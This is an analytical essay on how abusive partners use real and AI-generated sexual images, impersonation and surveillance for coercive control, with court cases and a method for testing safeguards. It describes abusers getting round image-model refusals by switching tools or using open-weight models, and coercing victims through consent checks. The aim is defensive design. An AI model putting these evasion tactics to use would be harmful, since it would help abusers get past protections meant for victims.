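Because *q* is what she believes, a safeguard can work perfectly and still not help her. If an app refuses to make the picture and the husband says he has it anyway, she cannot check, and *q* stays at 0.5. For *q* to fall, she would have to know that such tools usually refuse and believe that he could not find one that doesn't, which is hard to believe while anyone can download and change open-weight models.

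Threats also suit coercive control because, in the model, even an unlikely threat can enforce a small demand. She gives in whenever *q* is greater than *c* divided by *H*. If he wants her to miss a Friday evening with a friend, *c* might be 2, and with *H* at 80 she gives in if she sees more than a 2.5% chance that he means it. Even if the safeguards in the table lowered *q* to 0.2 and *H* to 45, their product would be 9, still well above 2. The safeguards would protect her from the large demand about the children but not from small ones like this. A controlling partner makes many small demands, and together they can take more from her than a single large one.

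Other parts of coercive control make the threat worse. A woman whose husband has driven away her friends has fewer people to tell that the picture is fake, so *H* rises. If he has carried out earlier threats, *q* rises. If he already controls her money and movements, one more concession may seem a small loss to her, so *c* falls.

The most serious omission is violence. Frances let her partner film her to avoid being hit. If the teacher also sees a 20% chance that her husband will assault her for refusing, and rates that harm at 90, this adds 18 to the expected harm of refusing. With *q* down to 0.2, the total is 16 + 18 = 34, which is more than 25, so she gives in even though the image safeguard has worked. For women in violent relationships, a better filter or a faster takedown may change very little until they are physically safe.

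Another assumption of the model is that giving in ends the matter. Suppose she believes that complying would only lower the chance of his sending the picture from 50% to 30%. Her expected loss from the picture would fall by 0.2 × 80 = 16 points, but she would lose 25 points by complying, so she does better to refuse. He may also repeat the demand. If she gives up fifty-two Friday evenings at 2 points each, she loses 104 points, far more than the 40 she was trying to avoid, but he asks for them one at a time. An adviser who explains this may change her decision without any change to the technology.

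Finally, the model includes harm only if he carries out the threat, but living under a threat is itself harmful. Stephen, one of the British interviewees, used to sleep eight hours a night, but after the threats he was lucky to sleep for two without getting up to check his phone. Louise tried to end her life while still unsure whether the woman threatening her would ever send the pictures. A safeguard that makes publication unlikely but leaves the victim unsure may do little for people like them.

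### Demands from strangers and from partners

The same threat can come from a criminal abroad or from the father of the victim's children. Flynn and colleagues describe four cases of sextortion for money, all of which began with someone the victim had met online. Soon after a friendly video call with a woman she had met on Facebook, Zainab received sexual fakes of herself and a threat to send them to her Facebook friends unless she paid. Lincoln refused to undress on a video call, and the people behind it made a fake from a shirtless photograph on his Facebook page. When he would not pay, they sent it to at least one friend. Neither victim had sent a sexual picture to anyone involved.

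Storey and Pina found the same division in The Cyber Helpline's records, where extortion was common after very brief relationships and much rarer after long ones. A stranger generally wants money and knows only what is on the victim's profile, while a former husband knows her manager, her mother and her route to work, and may want something other than money. Payment firms can sometimes help to stop a stranger by blocking the payment, but they have nothing to block when a former husband demands that she come home. Cutting off contact is also much harder when the couple share children, and it may provoke a violent man.

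Victims in Italy gave some idea of how common each demand is. *Prevalence and risk factors for nonconsensual distribution of intimate images* covers about 2,000 young adults, of whom 141 (6.8%) said that someone had threatened to spread sexual images of them. In *Prevalence and risk factors for nonconsensual distribution of intimate images*, the victims' answers about what the person wanted were:

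| What the victim thought the person wanted | Share of the 141 |
|---|---|
| To make the victim stay or come back | 18.4% |
| Money from the victim or family | 18.3% |
| Revenge for something in the past | 15.6% |
| More explicit pictures of the victim | 11.3% |
| Fun with friends | 8.5% |
| Sex, in person or online | 4.9% |
| Explicit pictures of other people | 1.4% |

The paper's printed count for money, 22 people, would be 15.6%, so either the count or the printed percentage must be wrong. With either number, keeping or regaining the relationship was about as common a demand as money, and about as common as all the sexual demands together. With only 141 people, each of the larger shares could be six or seven percentage points higher or lower, and the victims were guessing at someone else's motives. The question also covered images in general, most of which were presumably real. Still,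 a sextortion service designed only around payments would miss a large part of what these victims described.

Most perpetrators seem to be men. Flynn and colleagues cite studies, including Henry and Umbach's 2024 survey of sextortion, that found men commit sexual abuse through technology more often than women do.

Demands to resume the relationship are the easiest to document. NEA Report's *Ex-Boyfriend Accused of Sexual Extortion and Stalking in Jonesboro* (2025) describes an Arkansas case in which police accuse a 19-year-old man of threatening his former girlfriend through Facebook Messenger. She had blocked him, and she gave police screenshots of a Snapchat profile showing naked photographs. He allegedly said he would post more unless she went back to him. The pictures were apparently real. If the accusations are true, the first pictures served to convince her that he would post the rest,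 which raises *q* in the model almost to 1.

Abusers can also use images to demand silence. *Technology-facilitated gender-based violence against women and girls in sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of research, cites a Ugandan study in which perpetrators often used intimate images to threaten and silence women. Studies from Kenya describe men who threatened or shamed women with pictures the couple had earlier exchanged willingly. A woman who stays silent will not appear in police figures, so this demand is probably more common than the records suggest.

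The evidence on concessions over children is thinner. The University of Exeter's *Family courts are failing to recognise intimate image abuse as coercive control* summarises research by Dr Bishop, who argues that creating or keeping intimate images, or using them in court, can itself be abuse. She wants judges to ask whether a parent who submits one is continuing to control or discredit the other. Her research shows that sexual images enter disputes between separated parents, but not how often one parent privately offers to withhold a picture in return for more time with the children. Such an offer may leave no trace if the other parent accepts it.

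Partners also demand sex and more images, as Frances's did. Partners and strangers once needed a real image to extort another image, but now they can use a fake to obtain the first real one, which is harder for the victim to deny.

### United States v. Strahler

In an unusually well-documented case, James Strahler II, of Columbus, Ohio, used fakes, real pictures and threats of violence together against several women and their mothers. He harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*).

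*Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck's account based on court records, describes a woman who received texts from unknown numbers, violent voicemails and nude pictures after she ended a relationship with a man. She recognised some of the pictures as ones she had taken, but she had never seen others, which showed her changing her clothes and using the bathroom. She then received AI-made videos in which she appeared to have sex with various men, including her father. She could tell the videos were fake because they looked glossy and the body did not resemble hers. Her mother also received messages. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, cites a newspaper report that the two women received 31 calls and texts in nine days.

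She did not know who was sending them, and Strahler was among the friends she told. He offered to leave his phone on so that she could always reach him, and wrote, "My heart hurts seeing this happen to you." The fear he was causing anonymously gave her a reason to stay in touch with him. Making a demand would have revealed that he was the sender. Sextortion in the strict sense, which requires a demand, therefore doesn't cover everything an ex-partner can gain from a fake image.

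She went to the police in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, in January 2025. Strahler admitted sending the messages, including a voicemail in which he threatened to rape her. Kristen Winter, a detective on the case, told A&E Crime + Investigation (*An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted*) that police had no sextortion law to use at the time, so the charge was a misdemeanour for disseminating illicit images. A court order barred him from contacting the woman, and the jail released him.

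For a while the messages seemed to stop. In April, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026), she learned that her co-workers had received pictures of her. Some were real nudes, and others showed her face on pornographic images. Strahler had already admitted sending at least one of the pictures, so he evidently still had his files after his arrest. Local police warned him to leave her alone, and she then began getting calls from numbers disguised as her bosses'. Police searched his phone and found that he had targeted other women, at least two of whom he had also dated.

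The clearest demands went to the women's mothers. Strahler found the mothers' contact details and pictures online, sent them sexual fakes of their daughters and demanded that they send nude photographs of themselves. He threatened to send the fakes to friends, family and co-workers if they refused. He gave one mother an hour and told her she could "stop it all" by sending a picture. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he also mentioned the victims' home addresses in his threats and sent the colleagues of at least one woman videos that appeared to show her having sex with her father.

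In the model's terms, giving in would harm the mother, while most of the harm she fears would fall on her daughter. She may agree to things for her daughter's sake that she would refuse for her own, and she has every reason to believe him because he has sent such videos before. The daughter may not even know that anyone has made a demand. If only the person in the picture can use a safeguard, the mother is left to deal with him alone.

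It also hardly mattered whether anyone believed the videos were real. The first woman saw at once that they were fake, and her colleagues may have too. They would still have watched a sexual film with her face in it, and she would have had to go to work knowing that.

More women contacted the police in June 2025. Police arrested Strahler again on 12 June, and federal prosecutors charged him on 23 June. They said he had more than 24 AI platforms installed on his phone and had used more than 100 web-based models, so a refusal by any one of them would have delayed him little. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and producing obscene material depicting child sexual abuse. He was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law that makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and requires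 platforms to remove them. On 8 September 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Few abusive partners will face anything like that sentence. The Act caps the penalty for publishing images of adults at two years, so most of the 15 years must come from the other charges, including the offences involving children. Strahler also drew attention by sending his fakes to so many people, whereas a husband who only shows a picture to his wife may never come to a prosecutor's notice.

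## Impersonation, surveillance and isolation

An abusive partner can also use a sexual image without threatening anyone. He might open an account in the victim's name, post the image there and message people as if he were her. She may find out months later, from someone who believes they have been in touch with her.

### A profile in her name

A former partner already has most of what he needs to make a fake account in a woman's name look real: years of photographs, her birthday, the name of her employer, and the nicknames her friends use. He also needs sexual pictures, which may be real ones of her, synthetic ones, or pornography of a woman who resembles her. If the face on the rest of the profile is hers, few viewers will wonder whether the body is too. AI probably helps him most once a conversation is under way, because he can make new pictures when a stranger asks for more than he has.

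The consequences of impersonation depend on whom the abuser contacts. Eugene, the man in Flynn and colleagues' study, put sexual fakes of his former boyfriend on dating apps, where strangers expect to meet. That can put a victim in physical danger. WomensLaw covers impersonation by abusers in *Abuse Using Technology*, its legal guide for abuse survivors in the United States, and warns that a stranger who answers a post in the victim's name may assault her in the belief that her resistance is part of an agreed role-play. Taking the picture down does not protect her from a stranger who already has her address.

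An impersonator who writes to people the victim knows harms her more slowly. A colleague who thinks she has been flirting with him may become too familiar, avoid her, or tell others. She notices the change without knowing the cause. By the time she hears of the fake account, her colleagues have had weeks to get used to the story, and they mistake her denial for embarrassment.

Impersonation can continue for years without the victim's knowledge, so surveys of victims probably miss more of it than they do of threats. It also fits coercive control less neatly. A man who wants to frighten his former wife will make sure she finds the account, but hiding it does not make her obey him, and a man who does so may be acting out of sexual interest with no wish to run her life. She can still lose friends and work because of a hidden account, so an adviser who hears about a fake profile should ask what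 else he does.

### Collien Fernandes and Christian Ulmen

In March 2026 the German weekly *Der Spiegel* published the account of Collien Fernandes, an actress and television presenter, who accused her former husband, the actor Christian Ulmen, of impersonating her online for years. Ulmen rejects the accusations, and no court has found them true. His lawyer, Christian Schertz, accused the magazine of spreading "untrue facts" based on a one-sided account, according to Reuters' *German deepfake porn case sparks protests and pressure for change in law* (2026).

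In an AFP interview published in The Star's *German actress breaks silence in 'digital Pelicot' case*, Fernandes says that fake profiles in her name and falsified explicit images troubled her for years. She accuses Ulmen of sending fake nudes of her to various men and of using a manipulated version of her voice for explicit phone calls. She says he convinced 30 men this way, including some in her professional circle, that she was having a secret online affair with them. At dinner with a producer, she learned that he thought he had exchanged sexual messages with her.

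By her account, Ulmen confessed to her in a Hamburg hotel room in late 2024 but refused to name the men, saying he was "too ashamed". If that is right, withholding the names was itself a harm. She could correct the producer because he spoke to her, but not the men she could not identify, and any colleague might have been one of them.

The part of the story about AI is the least well supported. Ulmen denies making or spreading deepfake pornographic videos. According to Viply's *Zwei neue Entwicklungen im Fall Collien Fernandes vs. Christian Ulmen* (2026), the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg has barred *Der Spiegel* from giving the impression that he did, because the judges saw too little evidence to justify reporting that suspicion. They left other parts of the magazine's reporting on the accusations in place. The ruling concerns what the press may print and does not decide whether Ulmen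 is guilty.

The explicit material may not have required AI. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1432* (2026), a public record of reported harms involving AI, reproduces a Swiss news summary in which unknown people sent pornography featuring women who look "deceptively like her". That wording could describe either synthetic images or ordinary pornography with lookalikes. Building an image model to refuse such requests would not stop someone from sending lookalike pornography, because the sender doesn't need a model. Reporting the false account to the platform would work in either case.

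The investigations have moved between two countries. In December 2025, Fernandes filed a complaint on Mallorca, where the couple had lived since 2023. She told German television that she chose Spain because she thinks it protects women better, and the country has specialised courts for gender-based violence. She alleges repeated bodily harm, serious threats, disclosure of secrets and public insult. She also alleges usurpation of civil status, the Spanish offence of taking over another person's identity, which Reuters translates as "misrepresentation of marital status".

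Ribas and Torres Riera (2026), in *La Justicia española decidirá si investiga a un famoso actor alemán*, report an earlier case in which Spanish police arrested Ulmen in Palma in January 2023 over an episode of violence against Fernandes. They write that the authorities shelved the case because she did not want to testify against him.

In April 2026 the investigating judge on Mallorca declined the new complaint, reasoning that the essential acts had allegedly taken place in Germany or on digital platforms that publish in German (Walsroder Zeitung, *Fall Collien Fernandes*, 2026). A court upheld the referral to Germany in June (Ginzel, *Spanisches Gericht bestätigt Abgabe des Falls Fernandes an Deutschland*, 2026). On 24 November the provincial court of the Balearic Islands reversed that decision, and its ruling cannot be appealed. Spain will investigate what allegedly happened on Spanish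 territory.

German prosecutors are also investigating. In March the office in Itzehoe, in northern Germany, found grounds for an initial suspicion of stalking after reading the magazine's reports, according to News.at's *Anfangsverdacht bei Ermittlungen gegen Ulmen* (2026). The Potsdam office had been investigating suspected bodily harm for several months when it complained in October that evidence was missing. Fernandes publicly disputed this and gave her own explanation for the delays, according to ntv's *Collien Fernandes widerspricht Darstellung der Justiz* (2026). She finished giving her statement on 26 November, and the next day the Potsdam prosecutors said they were now investigating stalking as well. At the start of December 2026, authorities in two countries are investigating, and Ulmen is presumed innocent.

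The political effects came much faster than the legal ones. More than 10,000 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on the Sunday after the article appeared. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig said her ministry was drafting a bill to make producing pornographic deepfakes punishable by up to two years in prison. At that point, German law explicitly covered only their distribution. Fernandes replied that the draft would not have covered her case.

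The version that the cabinet adopted on 7 October 2026 comes closer to it. According to *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (Koever, 2026), this version would make it an offence to run a fake account in another person's name if the content could seriously damage that person's reputation. It would also give victims a right to have platforms delete unlawful content. It needs parliament's approval to become law.

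The new offence would apply whether the pictures are synthetic, stolen or borrowed from a lookalike, so prosecutors would not have to prove where they came from. It would not cover a husband who invents a stranger and flirts with his wife under that name to see whether she answers, because he has not used anyone's identity. It also might not cover a harmless-looking account in her name, because the harm to her reputation could be too small.

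The conduct she alleges is familiar to people who work with abused women, though fame makes the case unusual. *Digital violence in relationships*, a statement by Frauenhauskoordinierung, the German association that coordinates women's shelters, says that many shelter residents have experienced fake profiles, impersonation and intimate deepfakes. It adds that digital violence occurs in most cases of partner violence, alongside physical, financial or sexual violence. The association campaigns for a stronger law, and its statement gives no count of residents who faced fake images in particular.

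### How partners watch each other

An impersonator is much more convincing if he knows his victim's diary and contacts, and many controlling partners do. For *"A Stalker's Paradise"*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) interviewed 39 survivors of partner violence and 50 professionals who help them in New York. Like Sugiura and colleagues, they found that abusers seldom needed technical skill. Some owned the device or paid for the phone plan. Others guessed a password or forced the victim to reveal it, then used the phone or account through its ordinary screens, as an interface-bound attacker does. Abusers who wanted more access could install a ready-made spying app.

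*The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) examines five online forums where people discussed monitoring a partner, three of them devoted to infidelity. Posters who suspected their partners swapped advice on spyware and on using things already in the household, such as shared phone plans and accounts that copy messages to a second device. Some members encouraged the monitoring, and others talked a poster out of it. Forum posts are a skewed sample, since a man who already has his wife's passcode has no need to ask strangers for help, and the researchers could not check whether posters did what they described. Still, the posts show that people justified the monitoring to themselves as a search for the truth about an affair, which is also how a controlling partner tends to explain his demands.

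Moving out does not end this access. *Stories from Survivors* (Matthews, O'Leary and colleagues, 2017), based on interviews with 15 American survivors, divides their experience into physical control, escape and life apart. After escape, the abuser can no longer pick up the survivor's phone, but he may still know the answers to its security questions or have an old tablet that receives the family's photographs. Australian mothers interviewed for *"What's Mum's Password?"* (Dragiewicz, Woodlock and colleagues, 2022) also described fathers using the children and their devices to watch or contact the mothers.

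This access helps an abusive partner make or use a fake image. A shared photo library contains clear pictures of her face from many angles, including some she never put online, so locking her social media accounts protects her less than it would against a stranger. He can learn from her contact list whom to send a fake to, and from her messages whose opinion she fears most. He might see a job interview in her calendar and send the picture the day before.

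Monitoring can also spoil her attempts to get help. If he reads her email, he will see a helpline's reply or a platform's confirmation of her complaint. Strahler managed something similar without spying by posing as a sympathetic friend of the woman he was harassing, a role in which an abuser can learn his victim's plans from her directly.

### Where images and monitoring could combine

There is little evidence that partners combine surveillance with synthetic images. The forum and interview studies predate today's cheap image tools, and surveys about fake images do not cover phone monitoring. The table separates what victims and investigators have described from reasonable guesses.

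| Combination | With real images | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| He demands pictures to check where she is or what she is doing | Nearly documented: Frances's absent partner told her what to wear and do for the camera | Inferred: he may refuse to accept her photograph as proof |
| He threatens to share a picture unless she gives him a password or her location | Inferred: survivors describe forced passwords and victims describe image threats, but in separate studies | Inferred |
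| He takes her photographs and contacts from her phone, then sends a picture to people who matter to her | Plausible, since abusers have both kinds of access | Partly documented: Strahler found the mothers' details and pictures online, not on a phone |
| He poses as an invented suitor to test her loyalty | Inferred, and he needs no sexual image of her | Inferred, perhaps with a generated face |
| He uses a fake profile or picture to make her look unfaithful | The Home Office guidance lists false allegations made with photographs | Alleged: Fernandes says men believed in a secret relationship with her, but Ulmen denies making or spreading deepfakes |

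Image tools could give abusive partners a reason to demand more intrusive proof of where someone is. Suppose a woman is at her sister's house and her husband wants a photograph to prove it. Once he knows how easily anyone can fake a picture, he can reject hers and insist on a live video call or permanent location sharing. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens, and a husband who wants to follow her location may demand it anyway.

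Giving an abuser a password to stop him from sharing an image can make his later demands harder to refuse. In the model from the previous section, a victim gives in when the chance that he carries out the threat, *q*, multiplied by the harm if he does, *H*, is greater than the harm of giving in, *c*. Suppose a woman has just left her husband, who can send the image to her mother but not her employer. She puts *H* at 40 and *q* at 0.5, so *qH* is 20. He asks for the passcode to her phone, and she gives it because she puts *c* at 15. He copies her contacts, including her manager's number and the group chat for her child's class, which raises *H* to 80 and *qH* to 40. If he then tells her to drop her request about the children's weekends, for which *c* is 25, she gives in, though she would have refused the day before.

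The harm to her from giving up the passcode was greater than 15, but she could not easily see this when he asked. An adviser can tell her that a password is one of the worst things to give up, even though it seems like one of the smallest. If he already has it, changing it will not recover what he has copied. The change may also alert him, so a woman in a violent relationship needs to plan it with someone who knows about her safety.

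Inventing an affair is the combination that requires the least technology. A man who already reads his wife's messages can put real details into a false story, such as the name of a colleague she had lunch with. A fake picture of her with that colleague would then seem to confirm a story that her relatives can partly check. He may want to justify his surveillance, win her family's sympathy or gain an advantage in a dispute over the children. These motives fit what researchers know about controlling partners, but none has yet appeared in a well-documented case involving a synthetic image.

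### Isolation

Image-based abuse can isolate a woman even when her partner never tells her to stop seeing anyone. In 75 interviews, McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues found that victims often described a "social rupture" that divided life before the abuse from life after it, and that many withdrew from other people online and offline. Nearly all the images were probably real, but fakes seem likely to cause the same withdrawal, because the victim fears what other people have seen and what they think, and she cannot know either.

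Leaving social media is the most obvious step for a victim and often a sensible one, since it gives the abuser less new material and she no longer has to check for new posts. But safeguards should account for its drawbacks. She loses touch with friends who only ever wrote to her there. If a fake profile remains after her real one is gone, anyone who searches for her name finds only the fake. She also loses the place where she could have told everyone at once that the account was false, and she cannot report it to a platform that accepts impersonation reports only from its own users.

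Harm to a woman's work is harder to prove. Strahler sent pictures to his victims' colleagues, and Fernandes says that some of the men who thought they were in contact with her came from her professional circle. Neither account establishes that anyone lost a job because of a picture, and an employer who takes a dislike to a woman over one is unlikely to write that down. Dismissal records would also miss a teacher who resigns before anyone complains because she suspects that parents have seen a video, or a freelancer who stops advertising under her own name. A woman who loses income this way is easier for a partner to control financially.

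Speaking out does not necessarily end the isolation. After Fernandes went public, she received both widespread support and death threats. She told AFP that she was rebuilding through intensive therapy. Few victims have her audience, and most would have to explain the pictures to people who had never heard of them.

Relatives who doubt the denial may do the most damage, because they are the people she would otherwise turn to. A denial is weak evidence by itself, since a woman who had opened the account might also deny it out of shame. Her family's judgment therefore depends largely on what they thought of her beforehand. In an invented example, 1,000 women each have a brother who thinks there is a 10% chance that his sister would run a secret sexual profile. If 100 of the women do, and their brothers come across 30% of those profiles, the brothers see 30 real profiles. If someone fakes a profile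 of 2% of the other 900 women and sends it to their brothers, the brothers see 18 fakes. A brother who sees one of these profiles would be right to think it real about 63% of the time.

His estimate depends heavily on what he knows about her husband. If he knows that the husband has threatened to do this, he might put the chance of a fake at 20% instead of 2%. There would then be 180 fakes to 30 real profiles, so only about 14% of the links would be real. If instead the husband has spent a year hinting that she is unfaithful, and has raised the brother's first estimate from 10% to 30%, the brother would expect about 87% of the links to be real, with the chance of a fake still at 2%. A husband who prepares the family in this way needs a much less convincing picture. A woman who fears such a profile can therefore help herself by telling one or two relatives about the threat before any picture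 arrives, if she still has relatives she can speak to in private.

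## How to test a safeguard against a controlling partner

Many technical safeguards work only if a woman has privacy from her partner, just as she can warn her brother about a fake picture only if her husband is not listening. A bank that texts her a security code assumes that only she reads her phone. That is usually true when the thief is abroad, but a thief who lives with her often reads it too.

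### Why defences against strangers fail

Security engineers start from a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, what they want and how they would do it. These models seldom include partners. *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) describes a review of 40 papers on smart home security in which only one explicitly considered partner violence, and that one played down the risk. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) reports that the same 40 papers covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat.

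Most systems check a person's identity once, with a password, code or fingerprint, and then give access to whoever passes. Freed and colleagues coined the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI means user interface) for an abuser who passes this check and then uses only the ordinary screens. A firewall doesn't stop him because he doesn't need to break in. All but one of the 39 survivors in the study had stopped living with the abuser, so most of the accounts of living with one are from memory.

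Levy and Schneier consider parents, children, friends and carers as well as abusers, and find that attackers in close relationships often act from emotion. A thief gives up when a target takes more effort than it is worth, but a jealous husband may keep trying. Schneier recalls opening a combination padlock at home as a child by trying one number after another. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, which take just under fourteen hours to try at five seconds each.

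A partner has several other things that a stranger lacks:

| What he has | How it weakens a safeguard |
|---|---|
| Her phone | He can read security codes and replies to her complaints, sometimes without unlocking it |
| Her face and hands | He can hold the phone up to her, and one woman unlocked her husband's phone with his finger while he slept |
| Her passwords and history | He may know her passwords already, and he can answer security questions about her first pet or her mother's maiden name |
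| Her photographs | He needs no further material to make a fake |
| Time | He can try again every evening |
| Power to punish | He can make her hand over whatever he lacks, and make her afraid to use a safeguard that works |

The power to punish matters most because a partner can use it to get much of the rest. Freed and colleagues report ultimatums such as "give me your password or get out of my house". A lawyer also told them about a client who put up with online harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger. Levy and Schneier describe a related difficulty, which they call the "blank slate" problem. If a woman suddenly shuts her partner out of an account and has no innocent explanation, he learns that she distrusts him and may become violent. Advocates therefore sometimes advise a victim to leave his access in place for a while.

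Later research has refined this picture. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) asked people to explore smart home devices and look for ways to misuse them. Participants at every level of technical skill focused on non-technical misuse. The researchers propose replacing the "UI-bound" attacker with a "Functionality-Enabled" one, because ordinary features help an abuser more than they limit him. In *Threat Me Right*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) offer designers a checklist called HARMS (harassment, access, restrictions, manipulation and surveillance). Blackmail and fake evidence fall under manipulation. *Threat Me Right* finds that STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft introduced and companies widely use, covers only two of the five kinds of partner abuse that Slupska and Tanczer identified.

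Fake images require one more change to the threat model. Most of this research concerns a device or account that both partners use. When a man makes a fake nude, the attacker is a legitimate customer using his own phone, and the woman in the picture may never have heard of the app. Levy and Schneier argue that designers must protect anyone a product puts at risk, including people who did not buy it, and this applies especially clearly to image apps.

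It is also harder to establish who made an image when it is fake. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares a secretly filmed sex video, which may show the couple's flat or the man's tattoos, with an AI-made one. Anyone who has seen the woman's social media could have made the fake. If her partner made it, evidence of how he did so may still be on his devices or the AI service's computers, but investigators usually need a suspect before they can look there.

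### Where someone could step in

Many companies have a part in making and spreading such an image. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map eleven kinds of technology in five roles. The table adds what each could do and which of the three layers it belongs to.

| Role | Technologies | What someone there could do | Layer |
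|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, image models | Remove sexual images from the training data, refuse requests | Model |
| Creation | Apps, sites and chatbots that run a model | Refuse requests, require consent | App |
| Distribution | Social platforms, messaging services, pornography sites | Block or remove the picture | Hosting |
| Discovery | App stores, advertising platforms, search engines, deepfake forums | Stop listing or promoting the tools, close the forums | Mostly app |
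| Infrastructure | Sites where developers share models | Take down models built for abuse | Model |
| Infrastructure | Web hosts, domain name services, sign-in services | Withdraw the service | App |
| Payment | Card companies, payment services, cryptocurrencies | Refuse the payment, where a company controls it | App |

Legislators have used few of these points. Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly regulate technology companies. Most of the others punish the person who makes, requests or shares the image.

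The map is less complete for a controlling husband, who may never send the picture to anyone. Ding and colleagues also count threats only when they are made for financial gain, which leaves out a man who threatens his wife to make her stay. Their map shows which companies could act, but a designer still has to work out whether acting would help the wife.

### Four verdicts and five questions

Slupska and Tanczer borrow a method from the security specialist Adam Shostack, who asks designers what they are building, what can go wrong, what they should do about it, and whether they did a decent job. They apply it to a smart lock that a husband might have set up. He could delete his wife's account, check the log to see when she came home, or unlock the door from his phone just before she arrived to make her doubt her memory. Freed and colleagues also want engineers to review each new feature from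 the abuser's point of view.

The procedure below does the same for safeguards against fake images. It is a working tool that no study has validated, and it ends in one of four verdicts:

- *Prevents*: the partner cannot carry out the tactic by any means he is likely to have.
- *Slows*: he still can, but it takes more time, money or skill, or a greater risk of being caught.
- *Repairs*: he has carried out the tactic, and the safeguard limits the damage.
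- *No effect*: he can carry on as before.

A designer judges one safeguard at a time, against one tactic and at one of the stages that Matthews and colleagues described, because a safeguard that fails under physical control may work once the couple live apart. The designer reaches each verdict by answering five questions.

1. Which tactic does the safeguard interrupt? The designer should name the act, such as making a fake, threatening to send it, sending it or opening a false profile. A filter that blocks uploads can interrupt sending, but it does nothing about a picture he shows her on his own phone. If the safeguard interrupts no part of the tactic, the verdict is "no effect" and the test can stop.

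2. Does it hold if the partner controls the victim's device or presence? The designer should imagine him in the room with her phone in his hand, and her afraid of what he will do later. If he can pass the test with things he already has or can force from her, the verdict for that stage is again "no effect". A safeguard that never relies on her phone, face or password is much more likely to hold.

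3. Must the victim know of the image and report it? She may not know about a fake profile, and she may not dare to report a threat. Even when she does report, the person reading the complaint may not recognise the danger, because some abusers write threats in private code. Many of those Freed and colleagues interviewed said that victims had failed to get an abuser's page taken down and often did not understand why. A safeguard that starts with her report will usually earn "repairs" at best.

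4. Could the partner turn it against the victim? Abusers have set up two-step login on a victim's account with their own phone number, so that she could not get back in. Slupska and Tanczer admit that an abuser could exploit some of their own proposals. One is a notice to all users whenever somebody checks the lock's log, which would also tell him when she had checked it. Interviews with experts in *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) led to the advice that a tool for detecting an abuser on a phone should avoid automatic blocking, forced account changes and visible alerts. One expert feared that a lockout could remove a person's only route to support. None of the four verdicts records this kind of harm, so the designer should write a warning next to the verdict.

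5. How easily can the partner switch tools? If he can reach another tool the same evening, even a perfect refusal only slows him. Ding and colleagues give several examples of people moving on. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members went to a dedicated site. When a model-sharing site banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site. These cases show what groups of enthusiasts did. Some people must have given up at each ban, and nobody seems to have counted them.

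A safeguard therefore counts as "prevents" only if it works while the abusive partner is in the room and he has no other tool available.

### A live selfie under compulsion

In a consent check, an app tries to confirm that the person pictured agrees. Suppose the husband in the opening example wants to make a fake sexual image of his wife so that he can threaten her with it. He finds an app that makes such images only after the person in the photograph takes a live selfie. She has to look into the camera and turn her head, and the software compares her face with the one in the photograph.

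The check interrupts him only when he makes the image in that app. A fake he made elsewhere still works as a threat, and so does a false claim that he has one.

While they live together, the check fails if he holds up the phone and she is too frightened to refuse. The software may correctly confirm that she is awake and that her face matches the photograph, but it cannot determine why she is looking at the camera. Levy and Schneier likewise argue that a website very probably cannot tell when someone is logging in under threat of violence. Applying this to consent checks is an inference from research on passwords and phones, but a fairly safe one. Some women who had given up a password would still refuse a sexual image, though a woman who expects him to hit her may not feel able to refuse.

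The check works even if the victim does not discover or report anything. Her partner cannot use this app without her knowledge, so it offers some protection against a hidden profile or a fake that he plans to send secretly to her manager.

The record of the check is the greatest danger to her. After a forced selfie, the company may hold a dated entry recording that she consented, and her husband can show it to her sister, a police officer or a family court. She can no longer truthfully say that she never agreed to any such picture, and has to convince people who can see her face in the file that she agreed out of fear. Being made to pose is also degrading in itself, as Frances found with her partner's demands for pictures.

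Switching is easy as long as other apps have no check and anyone can download and change an open-weight model. The verdicts therefore differ with the situation:

| Situation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They live together and she is afraid to refuse | No effect, with a warning | He compels the selfie and gains a record of her "consent" |
| They live together and he wants to keep the fake secret | Slows | He has to find a tool without the check |
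| They have separated | Slows | He has to pressure her from a distance or change tools |
| A stranger wants the image | Slows | He has no hold over her yet, but he can change tools |
| He only pretends to have a fake | No effect | He needs no app |

Repeating the consent check in private a day later helps if she can be alone with her phone by then, but many controlled women cannot. Letting her withdraw consent later is also useful, provided the app does not notify him.

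Refusing to make any sexual images from photographs of real people would work better in the first situation, because he would gain nothing by forcing her to consent. The verdict would rise from "no effect" to "slows", and the warning would disappear. Adults who want such images of themselves could no longer use the app to make them, and a company may find that loss unacceptable. But a company that keeps the consent check should not present it as protection for people living with a violent partner.

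### If many acts are impulsive

This procedure assumes a determined man, but many people who make fakes say they were only curious or joking. Extra steps, delays and warnings, which designers call friction, might stop many of them. A husband who wants a fake after a quarrel may no longer want one the next morning. Controlling partners lose their tempers too, so friction could occasionally protect even a woman whose husband has dominated her for years. A company that judges a check only by the worst case might therefore conclude that it has no effect and drop it, even though it could have done some good.

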